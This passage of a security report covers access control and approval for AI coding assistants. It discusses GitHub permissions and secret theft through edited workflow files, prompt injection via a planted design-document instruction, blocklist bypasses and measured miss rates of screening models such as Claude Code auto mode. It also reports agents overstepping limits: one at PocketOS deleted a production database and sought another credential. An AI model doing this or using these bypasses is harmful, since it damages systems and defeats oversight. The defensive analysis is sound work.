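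Scheduled runs have no person whose rights can go into the formula. The organisation can leave that term out and rely on the other two, or use the rights of whoever owns the schedule. The second option adds a limit, but the job may fail when the owner changes roles.

The remaining rights are enough to put a malicious package into a pull request. The rule also covers only requests made with the linked token, so a stray credential like the one at PocketOS bypasses it. Someone has to define the task too, which is easier for resources than for actions because a developer can usually name the repository that needs a change.

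The code platform GitLab sells a version of linked identity. GitLab says that agents on its Duo Agent Platform act through their own service account, which is tied to the developer who started them. A commit then appears as the agent acting on behalf of a named person. GitLab's explanation covers attribution, but naming both on a commit does not by itself limit what the agent can access. To test whether the agent can write only where both the developer and the service account can, a buyer can ask it to change a repository that the developer can write to but the service account cannot, and then try the reverse.

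### Checking the chain at every request

A token's terms are fixed once the server issues it. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, propose checking delegation at each request instead. Their system, developed at Huawei, keeps a live graph of people, agents, resources and the links between them. To open a document, an agent needs both a chain of delegations from a person who may open it and an active session in a scope, such as a department or project, that covers the document. If someone removes the delegation or ends the session, the next check fails.

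A delegation in this model can be unrestricted, or it can cover only some actions and resources. It can also depend on a condition such as the network in use, expire at a set time, limit how many times agents may pass it on, or require several people's approval. The agent rules are added without changing the human permissions, so an organisation doesn't have to rewrite its access policy.

In the paper's coding example, a developer called Alice delegates to a Planner agent until the end of the day. The Planner gives one agent, DocReader, the right to read documents and may give another, Copilot, the right to write to the repository. A design document contains a planted instruction to push the repository's contents to production. DocReader may be influenced by the instruction, but it has no repository rights, so its own attempt to push would fail. This protection is weaker once Copilot has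 write access, because if DocReader includes the instruction in its summary, the Planner could pass it to Copilot, whose request would satisfy the access rules.

Ibrahim and Li prove that whenever the system grants an agent access, some person holds that access, a valid chain connects that person to the agent, and the agent has a session in a matching scope. However, that person need not be the one whose task the agent is doing. If Alice and a colleague both delegate to one agent in the same scope, the agent might use the colleague's rights on Alice's task unless the policy includes a condition preventing it. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent may act for several parties within a single task, so the problem could arise in practice. Giving the assistant a separate identity for each person or task would avoid it.

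The researchers measured how long these checks take on simulated document-sharing and workplace-chat systems, using OpenFGA, an open-source access-control engine. Each test ran 1,000 operations. The largest had 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 recorded relations. In that test, the median check took 6.8 milliseconds with the agent rules and 5.3 without them. The agent rules more than doubled the mean because they made a minority of checks much slower. Across the tests, median times for recording a new delegation and session ranged from 4.5 to 9.4 milliseconds. These delays are negligible for an assistant that spends minutes on a pull request. The results support the claim that the checks are fast enough to be practical. However, the tests did not include a code platform or a working assistant, so they don't show how well the checks contain attacks.

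The guarantee also depends on every action passing through a point that enforces the check, so a stray credential would bypass this system too.

### A register of assistants and their owners

Each of these designs needs a reliable list of which assistants exist and who is responsible for them. ABT Labs, which publishes material on governing agents, proposes a register with an identifier, a named owner, an accountable executive, a risk tier, the permitted systems and actions, and a status for each agent. An agent without an entry gets no credentials. That last condition gives people a reason to keep the register complete. The fictional organisation's entry might look like this:

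| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | package-updater |
| Owner and deputy | Two named members of the platform team |
| Who may start it | The daily schedule, and developers with write access to the repository concerned |
| Permitted access | Read, push a branch and open pull requests in three repositories |
| Where it runs | One approved container image in the build pipeline |
| Other assistants it may start | None |
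| Status and next review | Active; review in three months, or when the model or its tools change |

The deputy is needed in case the owner leaves. The review date addresses what the Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, calls identity drift, in which an agent's capabilities change while its level of trust and access stays the same. A vendor can cause this by updating a model, even if the customer changes nothing. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* also lists identities that remain after their agents are gone and dormant credentials that attackers can use. SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across systems, could help clean these up. An assistant that a developer starts under a borrowed login will still be missing from the register, because nobody has to issue it a credential.

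### NIST's project and the case for new standards

In NIST's draft concept paper of February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked for comments by 2 April on how to identify agents and control their access. They asked whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, and whether organisations should tie it to particular hardware or software. They also asked how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to link the agent to the person who approved that action. When an agent combines data from several sources, they asked who decides whether a user may see the result. The proposed project covers agents inside organisations and initially leaves out external agents from untrusted sources.

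The paper received more than 600 responses, which NIST drew on for its August post. The post criticises shared credentials, long-lived keys, broad access, running agents under local user accounts and relying heavily on human approval. On 27 October, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles give each agent minimal, temporary and revocable access and a distinct identity that investigators can trace to whoever launched it.

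The project has not yet produced a working demonstration. In a conference session on 10 November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) still described the demonstration as planned. According to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has released a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis. The final product will be a practice guide with example systems built from commercial technology.

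The "SI" in that title stands for "Super Intelligence", the term that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs US federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that the order keeps the existing legal definition and doesn't require changes to documents already issued. NIST's February paper therefore refers to AI agents and its newer project page to SI agents, with the same meaning. A search for federal guidance may miss relevant documents if it uses only one of the terms.

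NIST argues for building on existing standards because, in its view, most of the problems are decades old and OAuth, SPIFFE and short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens are already available. Newer extensions fill particular gaps, for instance by passing a request's limits along a chain of agents. The white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* similarly finds that current frameworks can handle simple agent scenarios, though it expects highly autonomous agents to raise harder questions.

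Others think these systems don't suit agents, because agents differ too much from earlier users. Kantara tried to extend its existing risk framework to agents but concluded that it needed a separate one, because agents can exist for seconds and people can copy them at scale. Ibrahim and Li argue that OAuth tokens cannot adapt after they are issued and become cumbersome when agents delegate to other agents. In a comment on NIST's post, the company Hushmesh called for a new architecture for agents that work across organisations, since each organisation would otherwise have to trust the others' administrators and key management. That problem is real, though Hushmesh has a commercial interest in its conclusion because it is developing such an architecture.

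The two camps disagree less than this suggests. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that commenters on a separate NIST request about agent security agreed that the agency's digital identity guidelines were the right foundation but incomplete for agents. NIST accepts that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten of its principles. For an assistant that works only in its owner's repositories, existing standards can already identify the assistant, the person and the permitted scope. The larger obstacle is that the code platform or the assistant may not support those standards. New standards would help most where one company's assistant hands work to another company's agent and no single authorisation server can vouch for both.

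## What the assistant may do in a repository

The fictional package updater now has its own account, with the right to read code, push a branch and open pull requests in three repositories. Code platforms do not offer exactly those rights. On GitHub, permission to push a branch also covers merging, and anyone who can push can often obtain the pipeline's secrets. An organisation therefore has to combine limits on the token, the repository, the machine and the network, and different people control each.

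### The rights inside write access

People often say "write access" when they mean several of these rights at once.

| Right | What it allows | GitHub permission |
|---|---|---|
| Read code | Copying files and their history | Contents, read |
| Push to a branch | Adding commits to a line of work | Contents, write |
| Open a pull request | Proposing a branch for merging | Pull requests, write |
| Approve | Counting as a reviewer of someone's change | Pull requests, write |
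| Merge | Adding a branch to the main code | Contents, write |
| Edit pipeline files | Changing what automated jobs do | Workflows, together with Contents |
| Change settings | Altering rules and access, or deleting the repository | Administration, write |
| Read secrets | Obtaining keys stored for the pipeline | None beyond the ability to change what a job runs |

In an older permissions list from GitHub, the request that merges one branch into another requires write access to Contents, which a push also needs. In *PAT tokens unable to add to merge a PR with the merge queue*, GitHub user mhemmings reported that a token could approve pull requests but could not set one to merge automatically until it also had write access to Contents. An administrator who lets an assistant push therefore cannot use the token's permissions to stop it from merging, and has to rely on branch rules. Opening and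 approving pull requests also share a permission. GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests, but an assistant with this permission might approve one opened by a colleague or another assistant.

Automated jobs commonly hold more permissions than they use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a study that found excess permissions in 99.8 per cent of 447,000 GitHub workflows, the files that define pipeline jobs. The paper also describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an older type of token that grants broad access. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. Summarising one repository's open issues requires only two of those tools, both read-only.

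### How a pipeline file opens the secrets

According to GitHub's *Secure use*, any user with write access to a repository has read access to all the secrets configured in it. This is because GitHub passes secrets to pipeline jobs, and files in the repository determine what those jobs do.

Suppose an assistant adds a step to a workflow file and pushes the change on a branch. If the workflow is set to run on every push, the pipeline runs that branch's version of the file. The new step can request a stored deployment key by name and send its value to an outside server. It could also print the key in the job's log in an encoded form, which GitHub's automatic redaction may miss because it largely looks for the exact value.

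The theft does not require a merge, so protecting the main branch does not prevent it. Amiran Alavidze, director of security engineering at the software company Zello, demonstrated it live at a 2025 conference, according to Conference Intel's *Not So Secret*. GitHub describes pipeline tools as "remote code execution as a service".

Alavidze also demonstrated two defences. An organisation can move secrets into a GitHub environment, a group of secrets with its own rules, so that a job cannot get them until a reviewer approves. It can also replace stored cloud keys with the temporary OpenID Connect credentials described earlier, and configure the cloud provider to issue them only to jobs on the main branch. Both defences are weaker on machines the organisation runs itself, where GitHub warns that one job may be able to read another's secrets.

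Blocking edits to workflow files helps, but a workflow often runs other files from the repository, such as tests and build scripts. The package updater has to edit the files that list a project's packages, and in some languages those files can also contain scripts that run during installation. It is safer to assume that the assistant can change what runs on its own branch, so jobs there should receive no secrets. As a default safeguard, GitHub runs no workflows on its hosted agent's pull request until someone with write access has reviewed the code and clicked a button, although a customer can turn this off.

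### Limits on the code platform

Token scope limits which repositories an assistant can reach and which kinds of request it can make. GitHub's older "classic" tokens reach every repository their owner can access and can be set never to expire. A developer's personal SSH key gives similarly broad access, according to GitHub's *Compromised runners*. In October 2022, GitHub introduced fine-grained tokens, which expire and offer more than 50 separate permissions (GitHub, 2022). *GitHub · Authentication*, an unofficial guide, lists 36 that apply to repositories.

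An organisation can also register its assistant as a GitHub App, which starts with no permissions. GitHub explains that when an app acts for a user, a request succeeds only if both have the necessary permission. This matches the intersection rule for linked identities. When the app acts on its own behalf, only its own permissions count. The app's owner can request more permissions, but these take effect only after the owner of each account that installed the app approves them. With personal tokens, a developer can give the next token broader permissions without asking anyone, unless the organisation prevents it.

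Branch rules can separate permissions that tokens cannot, such as pushing and merging. They can reserve the main branch for named people or require a pull request before any change. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* says that a required pull request does not necessarily need approval, so an administrator has to require approval too. GitHub's *About rulesets* says that repository administrators can edit the rules and exempt particular roles, teams or apps. An exempt assistant can bypass them. If several rules cover one branch, the strictest applies, so a repository's administrator cannot weaken an organisation-wide rule by adding a looser one. Anyone who can read the repository can view its active rules, which makes them easy to audit.

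Protected files need a separate control. An organisation can name code owners, who must approve changes to particular files before GitHub will merge them, but an altered workflow can run on the branch and steal a secret before anyone reviews it. A push rule blocks the change earlier by refusing any commit that touches a listed path. *7 Cool Things You Can Do with GitHub Rulesets* (ghsioux, 2025) gives an example rule that protects the whole workflow folder but exempts one repository role. It also suggests protecting deployment scripts and configuration files. An assistant's own rules files belong on the list too.

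GitHub offers push rules only for private and internal repositories on paid plans. Public projects can instead withhold the Workflows permission from the assistant's token. In the forum post *Control permissions does not allow adding workflow files*, a user shows GitHub refusing a push that added a workflow file, even though the token used for the push could write to the repository's contents.

### Limits on the machine and the network

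A sandbox can stop a misled assistant from reading the developer's keys or changing files outside the project. It does not limit what the assistant's token can do on the code platform, and the assistant can still read any key saved inside the project. Sandboxes can also fail. Rashidi reports that the Zero Day Initiative, which runs hacking contests, added coding agents as targets at its Berlin event in 2026. Entrants had to break through a security boundary during ordinary use of the product. They demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and the code editor Cursor, and one bug in Codex earned $40,000.

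Some organisations use a list of forbidden commands instead. A sample configuration from Anthropic blocks `curl`, a common program for making web requests, and forbids reading `.env` files, which often contain keys. Rashidi describes a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub. A language model proposed ways around each list, and researchers tried them in a sandbox. Between 69.0 and 98.6 per cent of the lists were vulnerable, depending on the type of bypass. Blocking `curl` does little if the assistant can write a short Python program that makes the same request. An allowlist, which blocks everything except named items, is more reliable because nobody has to think of every way around it.

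Network limits restrict where an assistant can send data and what it can download. The firewall on GitHub's hosted agent allows connections to GitHub's own hosts and, by default, to a recommended list that includes package registries for popular programming languages. According to GitHub, the firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool. It does not cover the machine's setup steps or Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are programs that give an assistant extra tools. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall.

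A simple attack could also succeed, because GitHub is always an allowed destination. The researchers who took credentials from three pipeline assistants in April sent the credentials out through GitHub. The firewall is still useful against cruder attempts. When it blocks a request, a warning on the pull request shows the reviewer the address and the command that tried to reach it.

### Central settings and the project's own files

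Anthropic says Claude Code reads settings from four files on a developer's machine, and an organisation can also deliver settings from Anthropic's console. When settings conflict, those the organisation manages centrally take precedence, according to jaan.to's *Claude Code Settings* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's reference. Command-line options come next, then the developer's settings for that project, the project's shared settings, and the developer's general settings. A file in the repository can therefore override a developer's general preferences.

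According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, teams can store permission settings with the code and distribute them to every developer, so anyone who can get a change merged may be able to loosen the assistant's permissions on colleagues' machines. A developer who downloads a stranger's project also downloads its settings. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a new project, but Rashidi records two flaws, both since patched, that took effect before the user answered. One allowed the project's code to run, and the other could leak data, including Anthropic keys.

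Central settings prevent much of this. Cato Networks, a network security company, says that these settings can control commands, file access and network domains, and that user and project settings cannot override them. Anthropic says an administrator can also use them to disable the mode that skips permission prompts. However, Claude Code's cloud sessions read only some of the settings files, so an organisation has to check that its restrictions apply there too. A developer with administrator rights on a laptop may be able to edit the central settings file.

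GitHub stores the firewall settings for its hosted agent on the platform, where a commit cannot change them. In July 2025 it let customers turn the firewall off from a repository's settings page (*Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent*, 16 July 2025). It added organisation-wide controls in April 2026, but by default these leave the decision to each repository (*Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*, 3 April 2026). The fictional organisation would therefore start with 40 separately controlled firewalls. It could keep the firewall on in every repository and stop repositories from adding allowed addresses. Setup steps would remain a gap, because a project defines them in a workflow file and the firewall does not cover them. According to GitHub's *Build guardrails*, a company with several organisations can also set a baseline for all of them, which each organisation's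 owners can tighten.

### What four products restrict by default

Most of the vendors' documentation has no date, so a security officer who relies on a default should save a copy of the page and record when they read it.

| Product | Default limit on changes | Default limit on the network | Who can loosen it | Date of documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent (hosted) | One branch of one repository, with no approving or merging | GitHub's hosts and a recommended list of package sources | Repository administrators, unless the organisation locks the firewall | Protections and firewall pages undated; organisation settings 3 April 2026 |
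| Claude Code (developer's machine) | In Manual mode, asks before editing and writes only in the starting folder; the starting mode depends on the customer's plan | No list of permitted domains until someone turns on the sandbox | The developer or the project's settings file, unless central settings prevent it | Undated |
| OpenAI Codex (developer's machine) | Writes only in the active workspace | No network access | The developer, through a setting that removes the sandbox and prompts | Undated |
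| GitHub Agentic Workflows (pipeline) | The assistant reads, and a separate job makes changes | Blocks all domains except those on a list | Whoever can edit the workflow | Undated |

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs assistants inside pipeline jobs, and a separate job makes the changes, which GitHub calls "safe outputs". This keeps write permissions away from the model but adds one job to each run. According to GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall*, the assistant still has full access to files inside its container, so secrets have to stay out of the container as well.

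The fictional package updater has to download packages. Copilot's defaults suit this, but with Codex someone would first have to allow network access. Once an assistant on a laptop can reach GitHub, whether it can merge depends on the developer's token and the repository's branch rules, not on the vendor's defaults. Copilot is the only product in the table whose documented defaults rule out merging.

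### Testing whether a permission is necessary

An administrator still has to find out which permissions a task needs. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this by removing permissions one at a time, to check whether an assistant's rules files, such as AGENTS.md, request access the task does not need.

In their main example, a developer asks an assistant to rename a function, but the rules file also tells it to upload an archive to an outside server. Their system, Aletheia, checks the file in four steps:

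1. A language model translates the file's requests into separate permissions. The upload needs permission to read the archive, run a transfer program and connect to the server.
2. The assistant does the task in a sandbox with all the requested permissions, and Aletheia tests the resulting code.
3. Aletheia removes one permission and restores the original project. The assistant repeats the task with the same rules file, including the instruction to upload.
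4. Aletheia tests the new code. If the code passed both times, the task did not need the permission, and Aletheia flags the file as suspicious.

Aletheia also checks that removing the permission really reduced the assistant's access. If the assistant loses the right to read one file but can still read the whole folder, a successful run proves nothing. In symbols, where A is the set of operations the sandbox allows:

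p is unnecessary ⇔ the full run passes ∧ the run without p passes ∧ A(without p) ⊊ A(full)

A file that requests n permissions takes n + 1 runs, so the upload example takes four.

Aletheia flagged all 314 attack files in a benchmark called AIShellJack. It also flagged three of 85 harmless files (3.5 per cent). Checking a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. At those rates, checking one harmless file in each of the fictional organisation's 40 repositories would take about half an hour, cost about $9 and raise one or two false alarms.

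Every result comes from one small Python renaming task and one model, GPT-5.5. Renaming a function requires almost no access, so nearly any request to upload data or read keys will look unnecessary. An attack on an assistant that publishes releases would be harder to detect, because that task itself needs network access and credentials. The test included only 85 harmless files, so the actual false-alarm rate could be close to 10 per cent. Shi and colleagues have not yet compared Aletheia with other defences against prompt injection.

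A file can also go undetected because the assistant failed one of the runs for an unrelated reason. An administrator can't simply remove every permission that Aletheia finds unnecessary, because an assistant with two editing tools, for example, can work without either one but still needs the other.

An organisation could apply the same method to an assistant's permissions. The fictional team could remove one permission, replay a sample of past package updates and see whether they still succeed. The sample would have to include unusual updates, or the team might remove a permission that the assistant needs only once a month.

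### Lending permissions for a few minutes

Parkinson and colleagues propose adjusting permissions while the assistant works, an approach they call elastic least privilege. The assistant starts with a small set of permissions and can temporarily receive more, within limits set by its owner. The system that issues its credentials deducts each temporary permission from a budget, which gradually refills. If the budget runs out, the system revokes all the temporary permissions. The organisation also bans certain combinations of permissions, regardless of the remaining budget.

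Each permission has a power, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. More powerful permissions have shorter loans, so the assistant might borrow read access for up to 60 minutes but write access for only 20. The charge per minute is:

charge = stiffness × sum of (power × hardening)

Hardening starts at 1 and rises when the assistant makes repeated requests. Stiffness rises as the assistant approaches a banned combination. The most important such combination is untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out. Stiffness is 1.5 when the assistant has one of these three and 3 when it has two, and the system refuses the third. The assistant can see the charges before it acts, so it can choose a method with a lower charge or return a permission early.

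In the worked example, the budget is 600 units and refills at five units a minute. To repair a failing build, the assistant reads the code for six minutes, borrows write access for another six, and uses 93 units. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. In another task, a planted instruction tells the assistant to collect private code and publish it. The assistant obtains read access to eight private repositories, for 11 to 18 minutes each, before the budget runs out. The budget limits how much it can read, but the system prevents the leak by refusing its attempts to publish, because the assistant has already combined untrusted text with private data.

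The example is a short simulation with illustrative numbers, and Parkinson and colleagues have not tested the design with a working assistant. It is unclear whether models would respond to the charges. In a study the paper cites, six of 11 models chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30 per cent of 544 scenarios. The bans and the budget would still hold if a model ignored the charges, as long as every credential passes through the system and someone has labelled private data and outgoing channels correctly.

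The design can also obstruct legitimate work. A planted instruction could use up the budget and stop the assistant's real task. A developer who wants to move private code into a public project would need an exception or a separate process to clean the code first.

### Whether anyone can know the needs in advance

The main objection to granting minimal permissions is that nobody can list what an assistant will need before it starts. A failing build might need one edit, or the fault might be in another repository. The objection is sound for open-ended work, and neither research project overcomes it. Aletheia's results apply only to the tested task, and elastic least privilege still requires an owner to set the limits on permissions.

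The objection is weaker for narrow, repeated jobs. The fictional updater produces 140 pull requests a week, which is enough to show which permissions it normally uses. A grant that is too narrow is also easier to correct than one that is too broad. When an app lacks a permission, GitHub refuses the request and names the permission needed, so the owner can decide whether to grant it. An unused permission causes no error and can remain for years. However, a refusal may lead an assistant to look for another credential, as the agent at PocketOS did when one failed. An organisation that narrows a grant should therefore also remove other credentials from the assistant's reach.

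Even in open-ended work, an assistant rarely needs certain rights. To fix a bug, it may need to read an unexpected file, but it rarely needs to merge its own change, rewrite branch rules or read a deployment key. The organisation can refuse those rights from the start and let the owner add repositories as the work requires.

### The rewritten grant

Suppose the developer's original token was a classic token with every scope, so it carried all the developer's rights. The fictional organisation replaces it with a GitHub App and adds rules to its three package repositories, all private.

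| Item | Original token | New grant | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories | All 40 | Three | The app's installation settings |
| Read code | Yes | Yes | Contents permission |
| Push | Any branch open to the developer | Branches that start with `package-updater/` | Branch rules that reserve all others for people |
| Open pull requests | Yes | Yes | Pull requests permission |
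| Approve | Other people's changes | No approval that counts | A rule requiring approval from a code owner, with only people as code owners |
| Merge | Yes | No | A rule allowing only named people to update the main branch |
| Edit pipeline files | Yes | No | No Workflows permission, and a push rule on the workflow folder |
| Change settings | Wherever the developer is an administrator | No | No Administration permission |
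| Read secrets | All those in repositories the developer can write to | None | Secrets in protected environments, and none for jobs on the updater's branches |
| Files on the machine | Everything the developer can read | The working copy | Sandbox |
| Network | Unrestricted | GitHub and the necessary package registries | Allowlist |
| Expiry | 90 days | One hour | GitHub's limit for this type of app token |

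The app must not appear on any rule's exemption list. Before the updater starts work, the team should use the app's token to attempt each forbidden action and confirm that GitHub refuses it.

Under the new grant, the updater can no longer change workflow files. These files often name third-party components that also need updates, so a person or a separate tool has to make those updates. None of the limits in the table would block a pull request that adds a malicious package, because the updater has to be able to propose new package versions.

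## Which actions a person must approve

The fictional package updater can still propose a malicious package, so someone has to judge the change itself. An organisation can ask a person to approve each command before it runs, each change before it is merged, or each release before it goes out. The approver has different information at each point.

### What the approver can see

| Approval point | What the approver sees | What usually stays out of view |
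|---|---|---|
| Prompt before a command | The command's text, and sometimes the assistant's explanation | What the scripts behind the command will do |
| Pull request review before merging | The changed lines, test results and discussion | The commands the assistant ran and the files it read |
| Sign-off before release | The version, the list of merged changes and the test results | Most individual lines, and much of what the build downloads |

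The text of a command can reveal very little about what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and then rebuilds a program. A file in the project defines what "clean" deletes, so the approval prompt is identical whether the command removes only the build files or the source code and its history. A prompt can also describe the action incorrectly.

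A pull request shows what the assistant changed but not how it made the changes. If the assistant read a password file along the way, the changed lines may not show it. A package update is also hard to judge from the changed lines, which may contain only a new version number and checksum, not the package's new code. OpenAI found that a model reviewing pull requests caught more critical problems, with fewer false alarms, when it could read the whole repository and run the code. Human reviewers probably benefit from the same access.

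Reviewing an agent's changes cannot replace approving its actions before it takes them. The agent at PocketOS deleted a production database before there was any change to review, so only an approval prompt or a technical limit could have stopped it.

### The AI4SDLC scale

AI4SDLC is a working group that writes guidance on AI in software development for the US Department of Defense (DoD). Its Code.mil guide, *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, defines six levels of autonomy. A team chooses a level for each task, so a developer may use several levels in one session.

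| Level | What the assistant may do | What the person does | Recommended tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Suggest | Give advice | Decides independently | Exploratory code review, learning |
| 1: Draft Artifacts | Draft text, code or plans | Applies changes by hand | Test cases, vulnerability analysis |
| 2: Propose Changes | Prepare a change and a test plan | Reviews and applies the change | Documentation, test cases, vulnerability analysis |
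| 3: Bounded Execution | Run commands in a restricted environment | Monitors, and can reverse the result | Automated test runs |
| 4: Create PR/MR | Open a pull request (GitLab calls it a merge request) but not merge it | Reviews the change and decides whether to merge | Routine package updates |
| 5: Autonomous Merge/Deploy | Merge and release changes | Monitors and handles exceptions | None in most environments |

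The guide recommends Levels 1 and 2 for broad adoption, though defence teams that handle more sensitive data should start at Levels 0 and 1. Production deployment should go no higher than Level 4, and preferably people should carry it out. Level 5 requires formal governance and an executive's authorisation.

As of the guide's 24 May 2026 version, the working group was still reviewing the scale and considering a structure better suited to work done while the developer is away. It does not appear to have published a revised scale since. The guide describes the current scale as suitable for adoption, so an organisation that uses it should record which version it uses.

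The fictional updater belongs at Level 4. The guide recommends that level for routine package updates and recommends that teams escalate any update that affects a security library or creates a licence conflict. The updater's original token also let it merge changes, which gave it Level 5 access that no executive had authorised. The new grant limits it to Level 4.

The updater also installs packages and runs tests, which is Level 3 work and can do more damage than opening a pull request. Its level alone does not fully describe it, so the organisation should also record the restrictions on its commands.

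### How well people review prompts

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful person would also accept nearly every prompt if nearly every command were safe, so these figures alone don't prove that users are careless.

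Better evidence comes from an experiment described in Anthropic's August announcement. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers might do better on systems they care about. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting an automated alternative.

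*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that those who read an agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful when approving its actions. Of the developers who carefully checked at least most of an agent's code, 61 per cent often approved one or more kinds of action without examining them closely, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. This habit was more common among developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents (70 per cent) than among those who did not (43 per cent), so training that only warns developers about the risks may change little. The survey relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits and cannot establish what causes them.

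Better approval prompts might help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 105 of 290 incident reports to problems with user review. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. People may read plans more carefully, but plans may also contain more to disagree with.

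### Having a model screen the actions

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a mode on 24 March in which a model, rather than the developer, reviews actions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in this mode by 12 November. Unattended runs launched from the command line still start in Manual mode.

Auto mode handles an action in one of three ways:

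1. Tools that only read or search run without screening, as do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without screening, because developers can review them later through version control.
3. A screening model checks everything else, including shell commands. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged.

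The screening model receives the user's messages and the assistant's actions, but not the assistant's explanations or the files it has read. This makes it harder for the assistant's arguments or text in a hostile file to get an action approved. When the screening model blocks an action, the assistant looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts a person or, in an unattended run, stops.

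In Anthropic's first tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. The share of dangerous actions it allowed has varied widely between tests.

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first report: real cases of Claude exceeding its instructions | 52 | 17% |
| Anthropic's first report: artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
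| Independent test, April 2026: deliberately ambiguous requests | 142 | 81% |
| Anthropic, August 2026: the commands from the experiment with testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Apollo Research with Anthropic, August 2026: artificial attacks, after improvements | Not stated | 7% (previously 12%) |

The 17 per cent figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the screening model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

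The 81 per cent figure comes from Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude requests such as cancelling "my stale job" on a system where other people's jobs had similar names. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions. Of these, 51 were edits to project files, which auto mode does not screen. When the usual command was missing, Claude often edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored items instead. Ji and colleagues chose these cases to be difficult and warn against comparing their figure directly with Anthropic's 17 per cent. But auto mode leaves the same gap in any project whose files control a live system.

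Auto mode still did far better than people in the August experiment. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both auto mode and a person would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, but users would have faced a prompt before every command. However, Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and wrote in its first report that auto mode does not replace careful human review of such changes.

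OpenAI's equivalent system reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate its internal use with 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed review and seven were refused. The system caught 90.3 per cent of artificial cases in which the assistant went too far. They warn that it does not guarantee security and does not review harmful actions inside the sandbox.

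Both systems mainly judge an action before anyone has seen its effects. Wu, Chen and colleagues built Caper, which runs the command first, in a container without network access. Caper records which files the command changed, which connections it attempted and which credentials it read. A model then compares these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the container to its earlier state and sends the assistant the reason.

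Wu, Chen and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Harm occurred in 62.7 per cent of tasks with Claude Code's auto mode, and in 6.9 per cent when Caper replaced auto mode's screening model. They used models from companies other than Anthropic for both the assistant and the screening, so the result reflects auto mode's design more than its performance with Anthropic's models. Caper cannot reverse anything that happens outside the container, and the tests did not include attackers who knew how it worked.

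### What an approval should cover

The files an approved action depends on can change before it runs. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) describes a reviewer who approves a workflow file that deploys cloud resources. The workflow reads other files that set the permissions of those resources. If someone edits one of these files after the approval, the deployment can grant permissions the reviewer never saw. A system that checks only the approved file will miss the edit and let the deployment run.

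Hossen calls all the repository files that a run is set up to read its authority set. An approval is bound to a file if a change to that file ends the approval. If A is the authority set and S is the set of files bound to the approval, then:

approval is sound ⇔ S includes all of A

approval is exact ⇔ S = A

A sound approval ends whenever something relevant changes. An exact approval also survives every irrelevant change.

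Hossen examined 5,251 commits in 20 public repositories to see how often the problem could arise. Of the 542 commits that changed a file in the authority set, 296 (55 per cent) left the main approved file untouched. These were ordinary changes, not attacks, and they occurred in 15 of the 20 repositories. Three repositories accounted for 203 of them, however, so the percentage could be quite different elsewhere. In one demonstration, Hossen changed a single line in a settings file to reduce the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero, and a check of the approved policy file still passed.

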